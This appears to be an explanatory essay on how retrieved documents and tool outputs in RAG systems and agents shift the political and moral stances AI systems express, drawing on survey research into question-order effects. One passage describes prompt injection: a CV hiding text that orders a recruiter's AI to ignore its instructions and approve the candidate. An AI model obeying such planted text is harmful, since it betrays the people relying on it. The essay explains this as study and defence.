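# How retrieved documents and tool outputs shift the values an AI system expresses

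## Retrieval, tools and expressed values

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, and the probability of each piece depends on all the text before it. Training fixes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it can recall unaided. Many AI systems now supplement that recall by searching the web, fetching files or running other programs, then adding the results to the model's input before it answers. Engineers adopted these methods mainly to get facts right. But people also ask these systems about abortion, immigration or whether a city should ban cars from its centre, and the added material can change the answers to such questions too. Survey researchers have long known of a similar effect in people, whose answers to one question depend on the questions before it.

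### A value question in a retrieval system

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents from a collection and places them in the model's input, and the model uses them to answer a question. For example, a resident might ask such a system, "Should our city ban cars from its centre?"

Before the resident asks a question, the system has already cut its documents into passages, and a second model, the embedding model, has turned each passage into a vector (a long list of numbers). Passages with similar meanings get vectors that lie close together. The question gets a vector too, though the system may rewrite it first. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys several ways of rewriting a query. In one of them, HyDE, a model generates a hypothetical answer and the system looks for passages that resemble it. This is fairly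 harmless for a question about a tax rate, but for a question about the car ban, a hypothetical answer in favour would tend to retrieve passages in favour.

The system then ranks the passages by comparing the question's vector with each passage's vector, often by the cosine of the angle between them, and keeps the closest few. *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (2026) treats this step as the main decision in the procedure. The system that Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) built in *Factual Yet One-Sided* shows how much ranking can exclude. For 210 contested questions, it searched a collection of 51,898 documents, retrieved the top 50 and, in its plainest version, passed five to the model, or about one document in ten thousand.

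Ranking passages by closeness in meaning does not keep the five passages balanced between opposing views. Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions*, point out that two documents with opposite views can share most of their vocabulary and so end up side by side. They argue that the field built retrieval for questions with one right answer, noting that only one of the 36 major RAG benchmarks they examined tests whether a system can put a range of opinions together. They also cite two earlier tests of retrievers. In one, the retrievers leaned toward supporting documents (about 58.5%), and in the other, the results covered every perspective in only 40% of cases.

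The system then assembles the input from which the model writes its answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends removing duplicates, covering different aspects of the query, preferring recent sources and attaching each passage's origin and date. Yang and colleagues used a simpler template. It starts with an instruction to answer a contested policy question from the retrieved documents only, followed by five numbered passages without titles, the question, and an instruction to write three to five sentences and not to refuse. Under that template, a passage from a shopkeepers' association and one from a transport ministry would be labelled only as items 1 and 2, and the model would have to infer from the wording who wrote each one.

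### The same question in the hands of an agent

In the system just described, the designer fixed the steps in advance. An agent is a system in which the model chooses, while it runs, whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. Tang and colleagues distinguish the two designs by who makes these decisions.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, describes how a model uses tools. The model receives a list of tools with a description of each. To use one, it writes a message addressed to that tool. The tool's output goes at the end of the conversation, and the application runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the model marks its turn as finished.

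An agent might begin by searching for "car-free city centre results" and get a page about cleaner air in one city. That page is still in the input when the model writes its second query, which may well be about air and health. If the first page had been about shop takings, the second query could have been different. Early results can therefore affect the answer both directly, as text in the input, and indirectly, through the later searches they prompt.

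Anthropic's *Context Engineering for AI Agents* explains that tool results, the model's own reasoning and the user's messages accumulate in a model's context, and that the model's recall of any one item gets worse as the total grows. Providers often set the context limit between 200,000 and 1,000,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), according to *CASHEWS* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious software. The argumentative passages in the collection that Yang and colleagues used have a median length of 66 words, so five of them fill perhaps half a page. By contrast, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, had models read political publications of up to 80,000 words before asking for their views. When a ChatGPT conversation outgrows the limit, OpenAI notes, the product drops part of it, favouring the newest and most relevant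 content when choosing what to keep, and the user may not know which parts are gone.

### Instructions, question and documents as one text

A model receives the instructions, the question and the documents as one sequence of tokens, even though they look separate to the user. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that, besides its parameters, the model can work only from what fits into this sequence, called the context window. Developers label each message with a role such as "user" or "tool", and training teaches the model to treat the roles differently. But the labels are also just text in the sequence. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls them useful engineering practice that creates no hard boundary.

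Security specialists worry about this because of prompt injection, an instruction hidden in content the model will process. David C gives the standard example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 blog post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. He imagines a job applicant who puts invisible text in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate. He doubts that anyone will ever fully solve the problem, because the model only predicts the next token and has no built-in distinction between data and instructions.

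A context effect is a change in the answer to a fixed question caused by other material in the input. It requires no hidden instruction or attacker. For example, a model's answer may become less supportive of a car ban when the input includes a web page with an honest report that shop takings fell. If the page instead contained invisible text ordering AI systems to call the ban a failure, that would be an injection.

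The difference matters for the remedies. OpenAI trains models to rank instructions by how far it trusts their source, and its *Model Spec* requires them to treat any instruction inside a tool output as information, not as a command. A model that kept this rule perfectly would ignore the invisible order. It would still take in the report about shop takings, because information is exactly what a tool output is there to supply. (Some of the resulting changes are justified, which the predictions for AI systems will have to allow for.)

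### Expressed values and four ways to measure them

An expressed value is a preference, moral judgement or political stance that a system shows in its answers or actions, whether or not it holds that value internally. Geng and colleagues use the word "belief" but make the same distinction. They measure models' statements and actions, and leave inner representations to later work. They add that even people can express beliefs they don't hold, for instance when a respondent gives the socially desirable answer.

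The oldest instrument is the survey item, which asks a model whether it supports or opposes a statement, or how strongly it agrees. Geng and colleagues used 51 political topics, from gun control to single-use plastics, with a supporting and an opposing statement for each. For the moral dilemmas in the same study, they also asked for a rating from 0 (full agreement with the opposing statement) to 100. They told the model not to hedge and to answer with a single letter or number. An assistant that would normally set out both sides of a car ban must then choose one answer, which may express a position that ordinary users would never see.

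A forced choice replaces the statement with two outcomes and offers no neutral option. For example, an AI system might have to choose between a city that closes its centre to cars and has five fewer road deaths a year, and one that keeps the centre open and saves two hundred jobs in its shops. If the choices are consistent enough, a researcher can use many such pairs to rank the outcomes or give each one a number on a scale.

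People mostly encounter a system's values in free text, which researchers have to convert into data. Yang and colleagues had a separate model label each answer as for, neutral or against, scored these +1, 0 and −1, and averaged the scores over all the questions. They left out refusals, blocked answers and labels that their software could not read, because counting those as 0 would have made a system that declines to answer look balanced. The labels seem adequate, since 45 of a sample of 50 matched labels that one of the researchers had reviewed. The average is harder to interpret. It was +0.043 on their unaltered collection, and a score that close to zero can come from neutral answers throughout or from answers for and against that cancel out. Their template also tells the model to use only the documents, so an answer that follows the documents partly reflects obedience to that instruction.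 The score doesn't show how much of the model's stance would remain under a less restrictive instruction.

The last kind of measure is the model's actions. In one test by Geng and colleagues, the model staffs a border checkpoint, with tools to list the applicants, inspect an application and record "approve" or "deny". In the published example, the model denied entry to a French business traveller who had no documents on file, and a second model, acting as judge, counted this as support for stricter immigration controls. That interpretation is generous, because an official who favours open borders might also turn away a traveller without papers if the job requires it. Comparing the model's actions on the same task before and after it does some reading removes part of the problem, since the rules of the job stay the same, but a single action is still weak evidence of a value.

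### Shifts, their direction and the three kinds of order

Models answer with some randomness, so an expressed value is best treated as a set of probabilities over the possible answers. Geng and colleagues define a shift as the change from p(answer | question), the probabilities when the model sees only the question, to p(answer | question, context), the probabilities when the input also includes other material. If a model backs a car ban in 60% of trials with no documents and in 75% with five documents about clean air, the shift is 15 percentage points.

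Comparing one answer from before a model reads a retrieved document or tool output with one from after does not show whether the text shifted the values it expresses. Even without added context, a model that backs a ban 60% of the time gives different answers in two independent trials 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). A count of changed answers therefore needs a baseline that measures how often answers change when the researcher repeats the question without the added text.

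The sign of a shift can also be misleading. For their 0-to-100 ratings, Geng and colleagues count movement as positive when it goes against the model's first answer: a rise from 30 to 45 scores +15, and a fall from 80 to 60 scores +20. This suits a debate in which the other side always disagrees with the model, but it doesn't record whether the material favored a higher or lower rating. Chance can also push the score above zero, because a first rating that is unusually high by chance will tend to be followed by a lower one.

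With an agent there is one more step, because the researcher does not choose the context. What a user sees is an average over everything the agent might have found:

p(answer | question, search allowed) = Σ p(context | question) × p(answer | question, context)

where the sum runs over the possible contexts. Two agents can differ in their answers on the car ban because they respond differently to the same pages, or because they search for different pages in the first place. An experiment that supplies fixed documents measures only the response.

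A context effect is called assimilation when it moves the answer toward the position or tone of the material, and contrast when it moves the answer away. If the documents describe a foreign city's highly successful car ban, the model may view the resident's plan more favourably (assimilation) or judge it feeble by comparison (contrast). Survey researchers have a theory of when people show each effect.

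Order matters in three places. One is the order in which an evaluator asks questions. If an evaluator asks about exhaust fumes and children's health and then, in the same conversation, about a car ban, the input for the second question includes the first question and the model's reply to it. Starting a new conversation for each question prevents this.

Option order is the sequence of answer choices within a question. The survey prompt that Geng and colleagues print lists the supporting statement as A and the opposing one as B, so a model that tends to pick A would look supportive on every topic. If the context didn't change this tendency, a before-and-after comparison would largely cancel it out, but it would still distort any claim about the model's initial position.

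Tang and colleagues mention the "lost-in-the-middle" effect, in which a model makes poorer use of material halfway through a long input, so the third of five retrieved passages may count for less than the first. A RAG system usually orders passages by how well they match the query, so researchers need to shuffle them to separate the effect of position from that of relevance. With an agent, the order depends on the model's own searches, and shuffling the passages requires recording the results of one run and replaying them in a different order.

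## What survey research says about the direction of context effects

In September 1997, Gallup asked 1,002 Americans whether President Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and asked the same about Vice President Al Gore. Half were asked about Clinton first and half about Gore first. *Conditions for Quantum Interference in Cognitive Sciences* (2013) reports that 50% called Clinton honest when his question came first and 57% did when it came after Gore's. Gore's figure fell from 68% when his question came first to 60% when it came second. The gap between the two men therefore shrank from 18 points when each was asked about first to 3 points when each was asked about second.

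With about 500 people in each half, chance alone typically produces a difference of about three points, so shifts of seven and eight points are probably real. They are small compared with the change over the next few weeks. By 3 October, Gallup had Clinton at 56% and Gore at 47%, which reversed their ranking. The order effect is visible only because Gallup asked comparable groups the questions in both orders at the same time.

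In a 2002 review of Gallup's order experiments, Moore described four of them and named the pattern in each. *Are Quantum Models for Order Effects Quantum?* (Moreira and Wichert, 2017) reprints his figures. In the other three, Gallup asked whether Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole, two leading Republicans, were honest; how many white people dislike black people and how many black people dislike white people; and whether Pete Rose and Shoeless Joe Jackson, two disgraced baseball players, should be eligible for the sport's Hall of Fame. The percentages for the race questions are the shares of people who answered "many" or "almost all".

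| Moore's name for the pattern | Subject of the question | Asked first | Asked second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assimilation | Clinton | 50% | 57% |
| | Gore | 68% | 60% |
| Contrast | Gingrich | 41% | 33% |
| | Dole | 60% | 64% |
| Additive | White people | 41% | 53% |
| | Black people | 46% | 56% |
| Subtractive | Rose | 64% | 52% |
| | Jackson | 45% | 33% |

Dole's four-point rise could be chance on its own, but most of the other shifts are too large for that. The baseball result doesn't fit neatly into either assimilation or contrast. Both figures fell, Rose's toward Jackson's and Jackson's away from Rose's, and the gap between them stayed at 19 points. Moore's labels describe the patterns but don't explain them. Gore's good reputation apparently helped Clinton while Dole's hurt Gingrich, even though each pair consisted of two prominent politicians from the same party and the question was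 the same.

### Target and standard

The social psychologists Schwarz and Bless (1991) proposed an explanation, the inclusion/exclusion model, in *Constructing reality and its alternatives*. They argue that to evaluate anything, a person needs a mental picture of the thing being judged (the target) and of what to compare it with (the standard). People form both pictures when they are asked a question, using whatever comes to mind most easily, and stop once they have enough for an answer they feel reasonably sure of. If the question is about politicians' honesty, the current head of government will probably come to mind on any day, while a minister who resigned years ago may come to mind only because the previous question mentioned her.

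The effect of such a reminder depends on whether people include it in their idea of what they are judging or compare it with what they are judging. Bless and Schwarz (2010) illustrate this with Richard Nixon in *Mental Construal and the Emergence of Assimilation and Contrast Effects*. Someone who has just thought about Nixon and then rates politicians in general can count him as one of them, which makes the group look less trustworthy. This effect is called assimilation. If the person rates Newt Gingrich instead, Nixon can't be included because he is a different person, but he can serve as a comparison that makes Gingrich look more honest than he otherwise would, an effect called contrast.

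Some simple arithmetic shows how this works. Suppose that a judgement depends on T − S, where T is the average score of everything in the picture of the target and S is the average for the standard. Adding an item with score c to a picture that already holds n items with average m changes that picture's average by

(c − m) / (n + 1)

Including the item in the target changes T and moves the judgement in the same direction as T, whereas including it in the standard changes S and moves the judgement in the opposite direction from S. Real judgements are surely messier, but the formula reproduces the model's predictions about effect size. An extreme item has more influence than a mild one, and an item that scores exactly the average has none.

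The n in the formula expresses the set size principle: the more items a person already has in mind, the less difference one more makes. If someone rates politicians by averaging four who each score 5 out of 10, remembering a crook who scores 0 lowers the average from 5 to 4. If they already had nine such politicians in mind, the same crook would lower it only to 4.5.

Schwarz and Bless tested the model on the Barschel affair, a West German scandal they liken to Watergate. Participants named politicians involved in it either before or after rating trustworthiness on a scale from 1 to 11. Naming them first lowered the rating of German politicians in general from 5.0 to 3.4. Other participants rated three politicians who had no part in the affair, and the average rose from 4.9 to 5.6. Schwarz and Bless (2007), in *Mental Construal Processes*, add that trust rose for each of the three.

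The result is elegant, but each condition had only eight participants, so one person answering six points higher would raise the average by 0.75, more than the whole rise for the named politicians. A later study by Bless and colleagues gives the finding some support. When participants had more untainted politicians in mind, the scandal did less to damage the image of politicians as a group and less to improve the image of individual politicians, as the set size principle predicts. Consistent with this, an election study by Simmons, Bickart and Lynch found that earlier questions had less influence on later political judgements as polling day approached, presumably because voters by then had more to draw on.

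### What decides where information goes

According to Bless and Schwarz, whether people include information in their mental picture of a target depends on why it came to mind, whether it describes the target, and whether using it would break the ordinary rules of conversation. Information that fails any of these tests is left out, and people can then use it in the standard they compare the target against. Schwarz and Bless treat inclusion as the default, so people should show assimilation unless something prompts them to leave the information out.

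People normally assume that a thought has occurred to them because it is relevant. If they suspect that it came from something irrelevant, they try to disregard it. Fritz Strack and colleagues had participants work with a list of trait words and then, in what looked like a separate study, judge a person whose behaviour was ambiguous. The judgements moved toward the traits on the list. But when the researchers first asked participants to recall the words, which reminded them where the ideas had come from, the judgements moved away from those traits.

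Whether people treat information as describing the target depends mostly on categories. A politician can represent politicians in general, and a party's reputation can affect how people see one of its members. But one politician is not an example of another, so thinking about one usually provides a comparison for the other. This explains why Americans can distrust Congress and trust their own representative, because a corrupt member lowers their opinion of the institution and makes their own representative look good.

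A few words can also be enough to change where people draw the boundaries. Strack, Schwarz and Gschneidinger asked students to write down good or bad events, either from the present or from several years earlier. Students who recalled good events from the present rated their happiness and satisfaction at 8.9 out of 11, against 7.1 for those who recalled bad ones. The order reversed for the older events, with ratings of 7.5 after good memories and 8.5 after bad ones. People count a happy event from last month as part of "my life now", but they use one from years ago as a standard for judging their life now.

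In a follow-up, first-year students recalled an event from the past two years, and good memories raised their satisfaction. When the instruction added "that is, before you came to the university", good memories lowered it. Both instructions covered the same two years, but the added words marked those years as a separate period.

The way items are presented can also change the direction of a context effect. Wedell, Parducci and Geiselman found that people rated a face as more attractive when it came after a less attractive one, but as less attractive when the two faces appeared side by side.

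The model can explain Gallup's results this way, though perhaps too easily. It predicts contrast for Dole and Gingrich because they are two individuals. Clinton and Gore are also two individuals, yet their ratings converged. The model can accommodate this if respondents thought of them as a single administration, so that Gore's reputation counted toward Clinton's. But someone with only the names and the model in September 1997 could have argued for either result.

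### Marriage, life and the rules of conversation

The best-known test of the conversational part of the model is a 1991 survey by Schwarz, Strack and Mai. It asked people how satisfied they were with their marriage or relationship and with life as a whole. The correlation between the answers was .32 when the life question came first and .67 when the marriage question came first. (A correlation of 0 means the answers have no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.) Thinking about their marriages first seems to have led people to give them more weight when judging their lives.

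Happily married people reported more satisfaction with life when they were asked about their marriage first, and unhappily married people reported less. These shifts partly cancel out in the average, so a comparison of average life satisfaction could easily have missed the effect of question order.

The number of areas covered by the earlier questions also mattered. When questions about work, leisure and marriage all came before the question about life, the correlation between answers about marriage and life fell to .43, because respondents had three areas of life in mind.

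The researchers then had the interviewer introduce the two questions together, as questions about two areas of well-being, happiness with marriage and happiness with life in general. Marriage still came first, but the correlation was only .18. Respondents apparently took the general question to be about the rest of their lives, since a considerate speaker doesn't repeat what the listener has just heard. A version that asked explicitly about life "aside from your marriage" produced almost the same correlation, .20. *Assimilation and contrast effects in part-whole question sequences*, the original paper, reports in its abstract that the whole survey included 456 adults.

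Page layout had the same influence in later work by Schwarz. The correlation was .59 when the two questions were in separate boxes on a printed form and .24 when one box enclosed both. In a similar experiment, Haberstroh and colleagues found assimilation among German participants, while Chinese participants showed contrast even without being told that the questions belonged together. Bless and Schwarz attribute this difference to Chinese participants paying closer attention to what the other person in a conversation already knows.

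The same reasoning fits an effect that pollsters know from questions about abortion. CBS News reports that once people have allowed for abortion in specific circumstances, they are less willing to say they approve of it in general. If they take the general question to be about all the other cases, they can give that answer without having changed their minds. A pollster who compared results with and without the specific questions first would see a drop in support and might take it for a change of values.

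### Subtraction and correction

Contrast can occur without a new standard when people exclude something they would normally include in the target. Schwarz and Bless call this subtraction. They demonstrated it with Richard von Weizsäcker, a widely admired German president who had belonged to the Christian Democratic Party for decades but whose office placed him above party politics. Participants who had answered no question about him rated the party's politicians at 5.2 out of 11. The rating was 6.5 after a question about which party he belonged to and 3.4 after a question about his office.

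Ratings of the rival Social Democrats stayed between 6.2 and 6.3. If participants had used Weizsäcker as a new standard, they should have rated the Social Democrats lower too. The steady rating suggests that the question about his office only removed a favorable example from their picture of his own party. Schwarz and Bless think that effects of this kind are rare, since they require someone who is already prominent in people's picture of whatever they are judging.

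A stimulus must also be relevant to the judgement to serve as a standard. In another experiment, participants rated how typically German wine, coffee and milk are. Those who had just estimated how often Germans drink vodka gave an average of 5.4 out of 9, against 4.4 for those who had estimated how often Germans drink beer. Estimating the calories in a glass of vodka or beer instead made little difference (4.4 and 4.5). Vodka was equally fresh in people's minds after either vodka question, but only the one about German drinking habits connected it with being German.

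Correction is a different process, in which people notice that something may be biasing them and try to compensate. Bless and Schwarz describe two versions. In Leonard Martin's, people try to exclude the intruding material but can't tell it apart from their own reaction to the target, so they discard some of that reaction too. Their judgement ends up further from the intruding material than it would have been without any influence.

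In the other version, people keep their mental pictures unchanged and adjust the final answer to correct for how they think they have been biased. Someone who has just rated the weather in Hawaii may want to give the American Midwest a 3, suspect that the comparison has made it look worse than it is, and answer 5. If the comparison had lowered the rating by only one point, the corrected rating is one point too high. Overcorrection makes a contrast effect look like assimilation, and vice versa, so researchers can't tell from the direction of a shift alone which process produced it.

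People correct for an influence only when they consider it improper. In a priming experiment (one that brings an idea to mind through a seemingly unrelated task), researchers present the two tasks as separate studies, so participants have reason to think one shouldn't affect the other. In an interview, people expect each question to build on the last. Bless and Schwarz note that awareness of the earlier task reliably produces contrast in priming experiments, but awareness of a previous question usually doesn't in surveys.

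### What happened when others repeated the experiments

Much of this work dates from the 1980s and 1990s, when psychologists often relied on small samples. In *Many Labs 2*, Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) repeated 28 published findings with 15,305 participants from 36 countries and territories, using plans that other researchers had reviewed before data collection began. Just over half of the findings held up by the usual statistical criterion, and the median effect was 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.60 in the original studies.

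The marriage study was among those that failed. With 7,460 participants, the correlation was .38 when the specific question came first and .44 when it came second, a small difference in the wrong direction. Klein and colleagues express the gap as q, which puts each correlation on a scale where differences are comparable and then subtracts:

q = arctanh(r, specific question first) − arctanh(r, general question first)

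The original correlations give q = 0.48, and the new ones give −0.07. Since other tasks might have interfered, Klein and colleagues also looked at the 470 people who answered these questions first, as in the original. In this group, both correlations were .41, so q was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.18. The original comparison used 100 people and had an interval from 0.07 to 0.88, so even that result was compatible with an effect too small to matter.

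A defender of the model could argue that respondents in the replication took the two questions as a pair and, following conversational rules, left their relationships out of the second answer, as people did when one box surrounded both questions. This is possible, and it would also explain the slight reversal. But the joint box had lowered the correlation to .24, well below any in the replication. The model is also hard to refute if a high correlation counts as inclusion and a low one as exclusion. A test is therefore informative only if the researchers establish beforehand how respondents will understand the questions.

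The evidence for priming is weaker. In 1979 Thomas Srull and Robert Wyer had people rearrange scrambled words into sentences and then read about a man called Donald, whose behaviour could be interpreted as hostile. Those given mostly hostile sentences rated him about three points more hostile on a scale from 0 to 10. McCarthy, Skowronski and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the comparison in 22 laboratories with 5,610 participants and found a difference of 0.08 points. Ratings of a list of ambiguous actions shifted by the same amount in the opposite direction.

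Wyer advised on the replication and voiced reservations before it began. In his study the two tasks had appeared to be separate pieces of research, and he thought it might matter that the new participants would complete both in a single packet in a classroom. McCarthy and colleagues replied that participants would probably still see the tasks as unrelated, and that other researchers had obtained the effect without the original arrangement. Wyer also told the journal's editor that the 1979 article might contain a statistical error. A similar study that he and Srull published a year later had standard deviations about six times as large, which would make the original effect much smaller relative to the spread of answers. The original study had 96 participants in 24 conditions, four in each.

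Many Labs 2 replicated a priming study closer to political opinion. In the original, people who had unscrambled sentences about heat expressed more concern about global warming than people whose sentences were about cold. Among 4,204 participants in the replication, the two groups expressed practically the same level of concern.

These failures weaken some parts of the inclusion/exclusion model more than others. Bless and Schwarz say that priming experiments, many of which used Donald or something like him, provide most of the evidence for their claim about why information comes to mind and for the resulting corrections. McCarthy and colleagues tested only the basic shift toward the primed idea. But if that shift is close to zero, an alert participant has little to correct, and the reported reversals need fresh evidence. The claim that categories determine the direction depends less on this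 kind of priming. In its central experiments, researchers asked people directly about a scandal or a president, but these experiments also need to be repeated with more than a few dozen participants.

Another problem is that Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist and leading researcher on assimilation and contrast, fabricated data for dozens of published papers. Bless and Schwarz cite him often. It is safest to give no weight to any experiment he co-authored, whether or not a journal has retracted it. This excludes an experiment in which questions about Colin Powell changed opinions of the Republican Party, an American counterpart to the Weizsäcker experiment. It also excludes the evidence that an admired politician makes his colleagues look worse, some of the work on how flexible categories affect the outcome, and a rival theory that Stapel based on his own studies. Stapel was not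 an author of the Barschel, Weizsäcker or marriage studies, or of the experiments on life events. He co-edited the book in which Schwarz and Bless restated their model in 2007, but that does not affect their data.

One result in Many Labs 2 supports the idea that people judge things against a standard. Participants imagined a goodbye present from a friend. In the original study, it was either a $45 scarf from a shop where scarves cost between $5 and $50, or a $55 coat from a shop where coats cost between $50 and $500. Klein and colleagues adjusted the prices for inflation and put the scenario to 7,646 people. Participants rated the friend who gave the scarf 5.50 out of 6 for generosity and the friend who gave the coat 4.61, a slightly larger effect than in the original study. The result shows that people's comparisons can outweigh the actual price of a gift, and that this effect holds in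 a large sample. It is not a question order effect, since the prices were part of the description.

### How large order effects are in ordinary surveys

The evidence for order effects in actual questionnaires is stronger than the evidence for effects from word-scrambling tasks. In Gallup's four experiments, order effects ranged from 4 to 12 percentage points. Wang and colleagues later examined 70 surveys, including Gallup's, and found that answers to back-to-back questions followed a numerical pattern called the QQ equality, according to Inside Science.

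Some effects are much larger. *Impact of question order on prioritisation of outcomes* describes a randomised trial in which patients chose which outcomes medical studies should measure. Some outcomes were clinical, and others were reported by patients themselves. Patients who saw the patient-reported outcomes first rated 66% of them as essential. Among patients who saw the clinical outcomes first, that figure was 23.7 percentage points higher, with a wide confidence interval of 10.5 to 40.8. Patients rated about 97% of the clinical outcomes as essential in either order. This looks like assimilation, but only the ratings of patient-reported outcomes shifted, perhaps because patients already agreed almost unanimously on the clinical ones.

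Context effects also occur with moral questions. *Attitudes towards assisted dying are influenced by question wording and order* compared two questionnaires on whether assisted dying should be legal. One described a patient in great pain and promised a thorough evaluation, while the other used terms such as "intentional killing". Support was higher with the sympathetic description, and the difference carried over to later questions about assisted dying for people with a mental illness or people who were tired of life. Most of the wording and order effects were big enough to matter in practice. Part of the carryover may be reasonable, since respondents who have just read about safeguards could assume that they also apply to the later questions.

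Other experiments found little or no effect. In *Question order effects*, Höhne and Goerres (2023) asked 874 members of a German online panel about political solidarity with their own country and with Europe, and the order of the questions made no detectable difference to the answers. In Many Labs 2, the order in which participants did unrelated tasks explained very little of the variation in results. A question seems to have much influence on the next one only if the two are connected, as the experiment on vodka and calories also suggested.

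Question order affects answers to general questions more than answers to specific ones. In a telephone survey of 1,699 adults in Oregon and Idaho, reported in *Contrast effects and subtraction in part-whole questions*, people answered a question about their state's economy differently when it followed a similar one about their local economy. *Question Order Effects in Multidimensional Risk Perception Measurement* summarises earlier research on such pairs, in which answers to the specific question stay fairly stable while answers to the general one move toward the specific answer in some studies and away from it in others.

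## What the survey theory and its rivals predict for AI systems

Suppose a user asks an AI system how far large companies can be trusted, and its search returns a news story about a supermarket chain that hid tests showing contaminated baby food. In the Barschel experiment, a scandal lowered ratings of politicians as a group but raised ratings of individual politicians who were not involved. If the system's answers follow the same pattern, the story should lower the system's rating of large companies in general and raise its rating of a rival chain.

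Applying the inclusion/exclusion model to a language model is only an analogy. The theory concerns people's mental pictures of a target and a standard, while a language model calculates probabilities for the next token. The analogy requires only that the language model's answers follow the same pattern as people's, not that it form mental pictures. This is plausible because language models learn from text in which people often generalise from examples and compare things of the same kind.

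A retrieved document also differs from an earlier survey question because it can supply facts the model never had, while the question mostly reminds people of things they already know. Schwarz and Bless add that people more readily suspect an improper influence when someone else presents the material than when a thought seems to be their own. But a RAG system presents its documents as the proper basis for the answer, so the model has little reason to set them aside. This should make assimilation more common than in people.

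### A small illustrative model

With one added constant, the T − S arithmetic for people's judgements also works as an illustration for AI systems, using invented numbers:

J = T − kS

J is the judgement, T and S are again the scores of the target and the standard, and the constant k sets how much the comparison counts. A document's valence d runs from −1 (very unfavourable) to +1 (very favourable) and enters either T or S with weight w. For example, if it enters T, then T becomes (1 − w)T + wd.

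Suppose T and S both start at 0, with w = 0.25 and k = 0.5. If the model includes a favourable story with d = 0.8 in the target, T rises to 0.20 and J = +0.20. If the model uses it in the standard instead, S rises to 0.20 and J = −0.10. The supermarket scandal, with d = −0.8, reverses the signs, so J is −0.20 for companies in general and +0.10 for the rival chain.

These two effects can cancel. If the model includes the favourable story in the target in a share p of runs and in the standard in the rest, the average judgement is 0.30p − 0.10, which is zero when p is one third. A researcher who finds no average shift should also check whether the answers have become more spread out.

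### General and specific questions

The survey theory's most distinctive prediction is that the same story will have opposite effects on answers to a general question and answers to a question about a comparable case. No published experiment seems to have tested this by keeping a retrieved text fixed and varying whether it bears on the target being judged or the standard it is judged against.

In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash decide 65 borderline requests, such as refund claims, under paraphrases of nine public policies. A lookup tool returned three similar past cases with each request. Changing the recorded decisions on those cases from "deny" to "approve" raised approval of the new request by 41.7 percentage points. The facts of the cases had the opposite effect. When they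 removed the recorded decisions, cases that deserved approval led to 26.2 points fewer approvals than cases that deserved denial.

The facts have the effect that the survey theory predicts when one case serves as a standard for another. But Yao and colleagues use the word "contrast" only for the direction of the effect, and they offer a second explanation. In one example, a customer wants a refund for a computer game after three hours of play, while three other customers had played for less than the two hours the rules allow. The model may have inferred from the comparison what the new request lacked, without raising its standard. A researcher could test this with strong past cases that reveal no such gap in the new request. Of the two explanations, only a raised standard would then predict fewer approvals.

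In an earlier experiment, reported in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024), models rated how relevant documents were to a search topic. They gave the same documents lower scores after highly relevant documents than after irrelevant ones, which also looks like contrast between comparable items. Being able to compare items affects ratings in other ways too. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports that ratings of gains and losses followed a steep curve when models rated each outcome in a separate prompt, but became almost linear when models rated them all together.

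The recorded decisions had a large effect, which suggests that a test with the supermarket story should separate facts from verdicts. A plain report of the hidden tests might make a rival chain look better, while an editorial concluding that no supermarket deserves trust would give the model a verdict to copy.

### Extreme, numerous and varied documents

An extreme story should have more influence than a mild one, but it may be in the opposite direction. Herr, Sherman and Fazio found that people's judgements moved toward moderate examples and away from extreme ones. Schwarz and Bless attribute this to resemblance, since people include an example in their idea of the target if the two are alike and otherwise compare the target with it. With the same weights as before, a story about a chain that pays its suppliers late (d = −0.3) would lower trust in companies in general by 0.075. A story about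 a chain that knowingly poisoned its customers (d = −1) might seem so unlike an ordinary company that it raises trust by 0.125.

More stories should have a larger effect, though each added story should matter less than the one before. The weight of 0.25 is the same as adding one item to a picture that already holds three. If those three are neutral and every retrieved story is as bad as the supermarket scandal, one story moves the judgement of companies in general to −0.20, three move it to −0.40 and five to −0.50. A more varied set of stories should have a smaller effect. If only one of the five is a scandal and the rest are neutral, the judgement falls only to −0.10.

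The weight in a real system may be much higher. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026), a model judging research ideas correctly dismissed some as unoriginal when it relied on its own knowledge. When it was given five related papers, it checked the same ideas against them, found no full match and called the ideas novel. The model had apparently used the five papers as its standard of comparison instead of what it already knew.

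Some evidence also counts against steady growth. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) had 12 models judge code, forum comments or meals after between 5 and 50 earlier judgements in the same conversation. The average shift was about five percentage points, and it was no larger after 50 judgements than after 5. Under the illustrative formula, it should have grown by about half. However, one of two follow-ups that measured token probabilities found more movement after 50. The direction of the shift is also unclear. Temkit concludes that models moved toward the earlier verdicts, but by the published scoring formula, runs of mostly "no" made another "no" less likely.

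### Warnings about bias

A developer might warn the model that the search results could be biased. According to the survey theory, people who suspect an improper influence leave the material out of their judgment and may overcorrect. A warned model's trust in companies should therefore fall less, or even end up higher than it would have been without the story.

Schwarz and Bless add that noticing and correcting a bias takes attention, while comparing two politicians takes very little. The closest equivalent in a language model is probably the amount of reasoning it can write before answering. If so, a model that must reply with a single letter should correct less than one that can reason at length, but still show contrast between the two supermarket chains.

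The failed replications of priming experiments leave this prediction with weak support. Warnings may also do little in practice. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) tested AI agents that chose between news articles and found that telling them not to favour any source did not remove their preferences. That instruction concerned publishers' names, so a warning about a particular story might work better.

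### Updating on evidence

A system that revised its answers exactly as the evidence required would also show context effects. Bayes' rule describes how such a system would treat the supermarket story:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

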